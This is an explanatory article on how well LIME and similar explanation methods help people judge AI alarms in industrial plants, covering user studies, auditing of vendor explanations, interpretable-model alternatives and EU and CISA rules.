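Anyone who went by the held-out score would have picked the worse classifier. The participants, who were not machine-learning experts, came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They looked at six documents, with up to six important words highlighted for each classifier, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. The study tested two explanation methods and two ways of choosing the documents, with 100 people for each of the four combinations. People were good at finding the better classifier in all four, and did better with LIME than with a simpler method that removes words until the prediction changes.

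Every group saw explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have done with the documents alone. But Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants looked at many of a model's mistakes on the newsgroup data and still missed the problem.

In the second experiment, people tried to repair the original classifier. Ten participants each saw ten explained documents and marked words that the classifier shouldn't use. The researchers retrained it once for each participant, without the words that person had marked, and showed each of the ten new classifiers to five more people. After another round, they had 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although no participant had seen those pages. Each round took a person only 3.6 minutes on average.

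This worked because anyone can tell that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism. Judging whether a model of a pump should use the motor current is much harder, so a plant would need engineers for the same job.

In the third and best-known experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. The classifier got two wrong, calling a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations of the same photos, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

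The study had no comparison group that looked at the photos a second time without explanations. A more serious gap is that every student judged a bad classifier, so an explanation that made people distrust any model would have produced the same fall in trust. To test for calibrated trust, the researchers would also have needed a good classifier, to see whether people kept trusting it.

### SP-LIME: choosing which cases to show

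Nobody has time to read thousands of explanations, so Ribeiro and colleagues designed SP-LIME (the SP stands for "submodular pick") to choose a small, varied set. The user sets a budget B, the number of explanations a person is willing to read. The procedure then works like this:

1. Explain many cases and put the absolute coefficients in a table W, with one row per case and one column per feature.
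2. Give each feature j an importance Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ), so that a feature that matters in many cases scores highly.
3. Define the coverage of a set of cases as the total importance of all the features that appear in at least one of their explanations.
4. Start with no cases and keep adding the one that raises coverage most, until there are B of them.

Finding the best set would take too long when there are many cases, but choosing step by step always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

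Here is an invented example with four alarms:

| | Vibration | Bearing temperature | Motor current | Flow | Week of the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alarm 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alarm 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Alarm 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Importance | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.63 |

Alarms 1 and 2 both have a coverage of 1.72, so SP-LIME picks one of them, say alarm 1. After that, alarm 2 would add nothing, alarm 3 would add 1.00 and alarm 4 would add 0.63. With a budget of two, the engineer sees alarms 1 and 3. The engineer needs a budget of three to see that the model sometimes relies on the week of the year.

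In the first two human experiments, people did better with documents chosen by SP-LIME than with random ones. In a table with seven sensors and the default limit of ten features, however, nearly every explanation gives every sensor a nonzero coefficient. If each column stands for a sensor, a single alarm then covers all seven, and the choice between cases becomes arbitrary. Keeping only the top two or three features of each explanation solves this, as does giving each bin its own column. SP-LIME also does not account for whether the predictions were right, so it makes sense to run it separately on the model's known errors.

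### What the combined evidence says

Many researchers have since tested whether people decide better with explanations. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines 33 studies of classification tasks. It measures performance as the share of correct decisions and gives effect sizes in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
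|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations, against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, only explanations that score features | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| The same, only studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from the AI's prediction, and little from the explanation. If people's accuracy typically varies by 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 is a gain of about one point. Even that may be too high, because the studies with the weakest methods reported the largest gains (0.28). Counterfactual explanations had an effect of −0.02, but the differences between types of explanation could easily be due to chance.

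Explanations seem to affect trust more than accuracy. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, found a moderate positive correlation between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. If trust rises and accuracy hardly changes, some of the extra trust probably goes to wrong predictions. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, cites an experiment in which people took the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence and didn't judge its content. When the AI was wrong, they did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

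*Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which experts could either make a prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. The results were more hopeful: experts who first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic judged their own ability more accurately, and they delegated more often and with better results. This suggests that a plant might gain more from a training session with well-chosen cases than from an explanatory chart beside every alarm.

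### Factory workers and circuit boards

The strongest result from industry, which is much better than the average, comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In this study, 48 workers at a Siemens factory checked 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. All the workers saw a reference image of a faultless board and the AI's quality score from 0 to 100. They were randomly assigned to one of two groups, and one group also saw a heatmap that marked where the AI suspected a defect. In a similar experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays.

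| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on faulty and faultless cases. With heatmaps, the factory workers followed more of the right predictions and overruled more of the wrong ones, without taking any longer. The radiologists followed more of both the right and the wrong predictions. Their overall accuracy still rose, because most of the AI's predictions were right.

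The figures for wrong predictions come from very few images. The AI's reported accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five of the 200 circuit boards and five of the 50 X-rays.

Heatmaps may also be easier to check than LIME's bar charts. A worker who sees a highlighted spot on a circuit board can look there for a missing component, whereas an operator who sees "bearing temperature in its top quarter" can confirm that the bearing is hot but not that the pump is failing. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with people from Mechanical Turk, the heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as the 7.7 points for experienced workers. This suggests that the heatmaps helped mainly by showing people where to look.

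### Security alerts

Alerts from network and sensor data are closer to LIME's usual industrial role, and the evidence on them is less encouraging. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that tested explanations on jet engines, studied a detector of attacks on drones. Their 57 participants had experience with AI or machine learning but were not necessarily security analysts. All judged the same 20 alerts, of which the detector had classified 14 correctly and six wrongly.

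One group saw only the detector's result. Another had a dashboard with SHAP values, partial dependence plots, counterfactuals and a tool for trying other inputs. A third could ask a language model about the same material. The researchers recorded each person's decision before and after using the interface.

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Language-model chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
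| Agreement with the detector | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Wrong first answer corrected when the detector was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Right first answer kept when the detector was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Both interfaces raised accuracy, but people with explanations scored barely above the 70% they would have got by accepting every verdict. They also became much more likely to give up a correct answer when the detector was wrong. With a less accurate detector, the same behaviour would have lowered accuracy. The difference between the two interfaces would not have shown up in questionnaires, because average trust was 4.20 for the dashboard and 4.23 for the chat.

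Reports from security operations centres, where analysts sort through alerts, suggest that explanations may also go unread. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a deployed explanation tool that analysts rarely used and that didn't make them more accurate. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, the most persistent obstacles are poor integration with analysts' other tools, explanations that don't match the concepts they work with, and delays during live investigations. The best format may depend on the user. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), a small study with simulated tasks, concludes that experienced analysts benefit from detailed explanations they can manipulate, such as counterfactuals.

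### What plant operators need

From 2022 to 2025, the European research project EXPLAIN developed explanations for pulp mills, mines, power plants and electronics factories. Its guidebook, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, draws on field studies and user tests of prototypes.

One of its main findings is that operators often don't separate the model from the explanation, although designers treat them as two systems. An operator may therefore reject a correct alarm because LIME produced an odd chart, or accept a wrong one because the chart looks sensible. For the misdiagnosed Salem pump, a chart showing "differential temperature" would have looked sensible. The guidebook recommends evaluating the quality of the model and of its explanations separately. A display could do the same by showing how often similar alarms have been correct, with a separate warning when the surrogate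 fits the model poorly.

Operators also think in terms of cause and effect, whereas feature importance usually reflects correlations. Even so, power-plant operators who tested an anomaly dashboard rated feature importance as its most helpful part. They wanted to use it to direct a colleague in the field to the right place, which requires only a reliable symptom. They also valued a comparison of the actual signal with its normal course, which otherwise took them a lot of manual work.

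Users also liked seeing past cases, especially with links to logbook entries that recorded what had solved the problem. But in another prototype, users found it confusing to see old trends drawn over current data. The guidebook calls it essential to show how uncertain a prediction is, but notes that some users didn't understand uncertainty bands. The power-plant operators wanted the AI only to alert them, not to make the decision, and they preferred a dashboard they could open on demand.

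These are mostly opinions about what was helpful, and the drone study shows how much people's opinions can differ from their decisions. The EXPLAIN Project also found it hard to recruit experienced operators for tests, which may be one reason better evidence is scarce.

### When a language model writes the explanation

A growing number of systems pass LIME or SHAP values to a language model, which turns them into a few sentences. The text is easier to read than a chart, but the language model can add claims that the numbers don't support.

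In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) tested five language models on 400 unfavourable predictions about loan applicants, employees and students. For each prediction, they gave the language models the person's data and the three features with the largest SHAP values. The language models made some plausible but false statements. Particular feature values triggered these errors, so the errors affected some social groups more than others. With a more faithful language model, the differences in accuracy between groups disappeared.

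The study didn't include industrial data, but narrative explanations pose an obvious risk in industrial settings. They are supposed to link features and outcomes as causes and effects, while SHAP and LIME describe only how the model's output depends on its inputs. Given a high coefficient for bearing temperature, a language model might offer the diagnosis that worn lubricant is overheating the bearing, even though lubricant appears nowhere in the SHAP or LIME explanation.

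*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a partial safeguard. One language model writes the text, and another extracts the rank, sign and value of each feature from it. The system compares these with the original SHAP table and sends any errors back for correction. This would catch a feature with the wrong sign, but the sentence about lubricant could pass because it can be consistent with every number in the table. A plant could avoid invented causes by using a fixed template, such as "The model's fault score is higher mainly because bearing temperature is in its top quarter," though the text would be less pleasant to read.

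Fluent text may also make people less critical. Participants in the drone study rated the chat as slightly more useful than the dashboard, but they kept fewer of their correct answers when using the chat. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found that greater trust and a stronger sense of understanding partly explained why people relied too much on an AI. The EXPLAIN Project considers language models promising as an interface but warns about invented content and overreliance.

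### A trial that a plant could run

Since results differ so much between tasks, a plant should test explanations on its own alarms and operators. A small trial could go like this:

1. Collect 60 past alarms with known outcomes, 40 right and 20 wrong, from a period after the model's training data. Draw them at random within each group, so that nobody picks the ones with convincing charts.
2. Recruit 12 operators who don't remember the incidents. Split the alarms into two halves, each with 20 right and 10 wrong ones.
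3. Let six operators see explanations for one half and the other six for the other half. Everyone judges all 60 alarms, and everyone sees the model's output and the sensor readings. Within each group of six, three operators start with the explained alarms and three with the others.
4. For each alarm, ask whether the operator would send a crew. Record the answer and the time taken, and don't reveal the outcome until the end.
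5. Score right and wrong alarms separately.

Step 1 is difficult because a plant often learns whether an alarm was right only if someone opened the machine, and crews mostly open machines when they believe the alarm. Alarms that a routine inspection later confirmed or ruled out are therefore particularly useful.

The trial yields 360 decisions with explanations and 360 without. The table gives invented results for two possible outcomes:

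| | No explanation | With explanations that help | With explanations that only raise trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alarms accepted | 192 of 240 (80%) | 216 of 240 (90%) | 228 of 240 (95%) |
| Wrong alarms accepted | 60 of 120 (50%) | 42 of 120 (35%) | 84 of 120 (70%) |
| All decisions that were correct | 252 of 360 (70%) | 294 of 360 (82%) | 264 of 360 (73%) |

Overall accuracy rises in both cases, even though the operators in the last column accept far more wrong alarms. Their accuracy rises only because two-thirds of the alarms in the trial are right. If half the plant's alarms were wrong, the same acceptance rates would lower accuracy from 65% to 62.5%. The plant should therefore apply the two rates to its own mix of right and wrong alarms before drawing a conclusion.

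With so few people, chance can easily produce a difference of several points. The 360 decisions in each condition are also not independent, since they come from the same 12 operators and the same 60 alarms. A simple check is to calculate each operator's acceptance rate for wrong alarms with and without explanations. If explanations made no difference, ten or more of the 12 operators would shift in the same direction only about 4% of the time. Operators may also apply what they learn from the charts to the unexplained alarms, which would make the effect look smaller. Comparing only the first half of each person's session avoids this but leaves out half the data.

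The plant could also ask operators for a decision before showing them the model's output, as in the drone study, to see whether they abandon correct answers. It could show some operators charts that belong to other alarms, and tell them so afterwards. If these mismatched charts raised acceptance as much as the real ones, the operators would be responding to the presence of a chart rather than its content.

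## Deciding whether LIME is enough for a high-risk decision

A trial with operators compares a model with explanations to the same model without them. It leaves out a third option, which is a model that people can read directly. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that high-stakes decisions call for this option. The argument has three steps:

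1. A separate explanation can never match a complicated model completely.
2. A readable model often predicts just as well.
3. Anyone making high-stakes decisions should therefore use a readable model instead of explaining a complicated one.

### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin argues that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to it and make the original unnecessary. If an explanation is right in 90% of cases, a user who can't tell which cases are wrong can't rely on it in any of them.

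LIME's surrogate differed from the model's output in all 160 tasks that Koriche and colleagues tested. Rudin suggests calling the output of such methods "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. Either term would suit LIME's coefficients, which are differences between averages.

But this argument is weaker against local explanations than global ones, because a local explanation only has to match the model in one region. The cold pump's anchor, "if temperature is in its bottom quarter, no alarm", is simpler than the model but never wrong. An engineer who can query the model can use a deletion test to check the particular explanation they need. Rudin's objection is strongest when nobody can run such a check.

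### Do readable models predict as well?

Rudin makes this claim mainly for structured data with naturally meaningful features. Part of the evidence comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, using repair tickets, manhole inspections and cable records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team improved performance more by correcting the data, which it could do because it could interpret the results. Its most accurate models were small and used meaningful features.

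A table of pump temperatures and currents is data of this kind, but the result won't hold for every table. In Eshbaugh's experiment, a linear model predicted insurance costs clearly less accurately than a neural network, though a short decision tree might have narrowed the gap. The type of readable model matters too, since a small tree, unlike a linear surrogate, can reproduce the hot pump's alarm.

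Rudin describes the search for a good readable model as a minimisation:

min over f in F of [ share of training records that f misclassifies + λ · size(f) ]

F is a family of readable models, such as lists of if-then rules, and size(f) is the number of rules. With λ = 0.01, the search adds a rule only if it lowers the training error by at least one percentage point. LIME's objective has the same form, but LIME fits its surrogate to another model's predictions, while this search fits a model to actual outcomes. The search can be very slow in the worst case, but an algorithm called CORELS finished it in under a minute on a dataset of criminal records from Florida. The three rules it found predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score with more than 130 inputs.

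A model with fewer inputs is also less likely to receive a wrong one. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of containing an error, 73% of the scores will be based on at least one wrong entry. At the same error rate, a network detector with 61 inputs would have a wrong one 46% of the time, and a pump model with seven inputs 7% of the time.

A plant can settle the question for its own data by testing both kinds of model on machines and periods left out of the training data. A random split could favour the complicated model because such models are good at learning shortcuts, like the timestamps in Roy and Minu's attack data.

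### Replies to the argument

Rudin concedes that some high-stakes problems may need a black box, but she had not come across one. Critics have questioned both what counts as a readable model and how widely such models can be used.

According to *No silver bullet*, "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition, and even models called interpretable need explaining. A tree with hundreds of leaves is one example. A short tree can also mislead. If it checks flow first and then raises an alarm above 95 °C in both branches, every path mentions flow, although flow never affects the result. An engineer can spot this by reading a small tree, so the criticism is a reason to keep models small rather than to prefer black boxes.

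*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that readable models can't adequately represent many real problems. It cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. The same argument would apply to an opaque detector that catches more dangerous faults than a readable one, provided it still does so when tested on machines that weren't in its training data.

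Raw signals are the clearest case, because a vibration sensor that takes 20,000 readings a second doesn't produce columns that mean anything on their own. Engineers can often compute meaningful ones, such as the energy at the frequencies where a worn bearing vibrates, and train a small decision tree on them. If a neural network trained on the raw signal still performs clearly better, the plant has a good reason to use it and explain it afterwards.

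Having a legacy model in place is a weaker reason to rely on post-hoc explanations such as LIME. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* lists existing investment among the reasons people market these explanations as an alternative to interpretable models. Past spending doesn't make a model safer, but replacing an approved detector costs money and may introduce new faults.

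A plant can neither open nor replace some vendor systems. Rudin sees no way around trade secrets except through policy, and notes that a company can profit from a model without being responsible for its individual mistakes. One of Rudin's proposals would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally good readable model exists. A milder one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. A plant can ask for that report in a purchase contract without waiting for a law. It can also train a small readable model on its own logs, run it beside the vendor's system, and inspect the machine when their predictions differ. The small model doesn't explain the vendor's, but it provides a second prediction with reasons that anyone can check.

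### Checking explanations from a supplier

Some vendors provide explanations along with the predictions and allow no other access. A vendor who controls both can make the explanations misleading. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) asked how much data an outsider would need to check the explanations.

In their framework, the explanation of a prediction for an input x consists of a region R around x and a simple classifier g that is supposed to imitate the model f inside R. The auditor receives n records drawn at random from the data, with the model's label and the explanation for each, but can't choose or alter the records. Three quantities matter:

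- The local loss is the share of records in R on which g and f disagree, or P(g(x′) ≠ f(x′) given that x′ is in R).
- The explainability loss is the share of all inputs whose local loss reaches a limit γ that the auditor has chosen.
- The locality λ is the share of the data that falls inside the smallest region.

The auditor wants to estimate the explainability loss. The only way to check an explanation is to find other records in its region, so small regions require a lot of data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of records has to grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ. With fewer, any auditor will get the estimate wrong at least a third of the time for some combination of model and explanations. They also describe an auditing method that succeeds with about

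1/ε₂² + 1/(λ · γ² · ε₁²)

records, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here ε₁ is the tolerated relative error in the limit γ, and ε₂ is the tolerated error in the estimate.

Suppose the auditor wants 100 other records in a region. If an anchor covers 5% of the data, this takes about 2,000 records. For LIME with seven sensors and quartile bins, a natural choice of region is all records that share all seven bins with the input. If the sensors varied independently, one record in 16,384 would fall in that region, so the auditor would need 1.6 million records, or 187 years of hourly readings from one pump. If the sensors were linked, more records would fall in the region and the wait would be shorter.

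More sensors can make the problem far worse. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example where the data lie on three nested spheres and the model puts the middle sphere in a different class. At a point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of dimensions. This coverage limit is one record in 729 for seven dimensions and one in 4 × 10²⁸ for 61. The problem is probably less severe with real sensor data, because channels that move together act like fewer dimensions.

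The result doesn't cover SHAP, which has no clear region. An explanation can also pass the audit and still be untrustworthy, since g can match the model's labels but mislead in some other way.

Auditing is easier when regions are broad and dimensions are few, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider anchors auditable on small tables. Otherwise, they see no way forward except an independent auditor with more access, perhaps to the model's parameters or training data. For a single alarm, it would already help a great deal if the auditor could send the model altered records, and so draw samples inside the region instead of waiting for the plant to produce them. By the rule that Havasi and colleagues use, 459 samples without a disagreement would be enough, however small the region is. A plant that runs LIME itself can already send altered records to the model.

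Narrowing the question can also reduce the number of queries an audit needs. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) studied auditors who choose their own queries and want to know only whether a model uses a particular feature. For a linear classifier, one counterfactual explanation is enough. The counterfactual is the nearest input with the opposite label, which is reached by moving perpendicular to the boundary, so any feature that stays the same has a weight of zero. Anchors may not help at all in the worst case, but they reduced the number of queries considerably in experiments. These results assume that the supplier answers truthfully.

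Swapping a suspicious field between records, as in the search for shortcuts, works on any model and doesn't require an explanation method. If the swap changes the output for at least 1% of records, a random sample of 299 records has at least a 95% chance of including one of them. A plant could make this test a condition of buying a detector.

### What the rules require

None of the main official texts calls for LIME or any other particular explanation method.

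The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. Under Annex III, these include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system that serves only efficiency, convenience or quality control doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

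A model that schedules condenser cleaning would therefore probably fall outside the definition, while one that cuts off a gas supply at dangerous pressure would meet it. Recital 55 of the original act excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity. This probably rules out most intrusion detectors, although one that can shut down a process by itself is harder to classify.

The same amendment postponed the high-risk duties, which should have applied from August 2026:

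| System | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, including critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the EU product laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Such existing systems, if intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Machinery now follows its own regulation, to which the Commission must add matching AI requirements by August 2028.

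Three articles of the AI Act deal with explanations, and the amendment left them unchanged. *Article 13*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must state its expected accuracy and, "where applicable", describe any features that help explain the output. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, an engineering guide, treats explanation techniques as one way to help meet these duties. A readable model could meet them more directly.

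Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight. The people overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, avoid relying on it automatically, and override the output or stop the system. The article gives available interpretation tools as an example of what they might take into account when interpreting the output, which is the closest the act comes to mentioning LIME.

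Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation. According to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, an organisation using AI must explain the AI's role in a decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. But the article excludes the critical-infrastructure systems in Annex III, so the right doesn't cover an alarm at a water plant.

Official security advice is voluntary and more sceptical. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) jointly with eight other agencies in the United States and six allied countries. The guidance encourages owners of operational technology (systems that monitor or control physical equipment) to explore interpretable models or explanation tools "where possible", but says it is an open question whether these techniques are adequate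 for such settings.

Its firmer recommendations concern the system around the model. Owners should limit what the AI can control without a human in the loop and decide in advance when to fall back on a system without AI. They should know the ratio of false alarms to real ones, and train staff to check outputs against other sensors or their own senses. Contracts should require vendors to disclose AI features, report any sign that the AI gives improper advice, and let the operator switch those features off under agreed conditions.

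### A decision procedure

Whether LIME is enough depends mostly on what happens after someone reads the explanation, or if nobody does.

| Use | Result of a wrong explanation | Is LIME enough? | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | An engineer follows a false lead | Yes, for finding things to check | A rerun, then a direct test of the suspicious feature |
| Advice to an operator | A crew opens a healthy pump or leaves a failing one running | Only alongside the model's record on similar alarms | Stability, fidelity and new-sample tests, and a trial with operators |
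| Automatic action | Nobody reads it before the system acts | No | Tests of the model itself, of independent safety limits and of the fallback |

A plant could work through the decision as follows:

1. Write down what a wrong output would cost and how quickly someone could undo the action.
2. Build the best readable model and compare it with the complicated one on unseen machines and periods. If the difference is too small to matter, use the readable one.
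3. Classify the use by what people do in practice. If operators accept nearly every alarm, as many participants did in the drone study, the system in effect acts automatically.
4. Set the pass marks before running the tests in the table.
5. Decide what the operator will see if an explanation fails, such as the raw readings beside their permitted limits.
6. Repeat the tests after retraining, a sensor replacement or a new operating mode.

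When LIME explanations are used to advise operators, the plant can check its records to see whether an explanation should change the decision. Suppose stopping a pump costs $20,000 and ignoring a real fault costs $200,000. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above 10%. In an invented log of 200 alarms, LIME ranked differential temperature first in 120, and 60 of those were real. It ranked bearing temperature first in the other 80, and only two of those (2.5%) were real. The 95% confidence interval for that rate reaches about 9%, which is still below the 10% threshold. The operator should therefore stop the pump for the first kind of alarm and order a cheaper check for the second.

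If 30% of each kind of alarm had been real, the operator should have stopped the pump either way, and the chart would only have suggested where to look. The plant should confirm any such pattern on later alarms, because with many sensors, one will look unreliable by chance.

A model that acts automatically has to be judged by its error rate on test cases. About 3,000 independent test cases without a wrong shutdown would show with 95% confidence that the rate of wrong shutdowns is below one in 1,000. Rare faults seldom provide that many cases, so the plant also needs fixed limits that work without the model. LIME can still help engineers look for shortcuts the model has learned before the system goes live and investigate incidents afterwards.

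### The record to keep

CISA recommends logging the AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps. To reconstruct and judge an explanation, the plant also needs:

- the version of the model, and the class that LIME explained
- the LIME software and version, all settings, the random seed, and the reference data with their dates
- the surrogate's intercept, coefficients and R²
- the latest test results, the pass marks, and the events that will make them out of date
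- the accuracy of the best readable model, and the reason for not using it
- what the operator saw and did, and what the crew found

An engineer can reproduce the explanation exactly from the model, settings, seed and reference data. Most dismissed alarms will have no findings from the crew, so the plant should inspect a small random sample of them.
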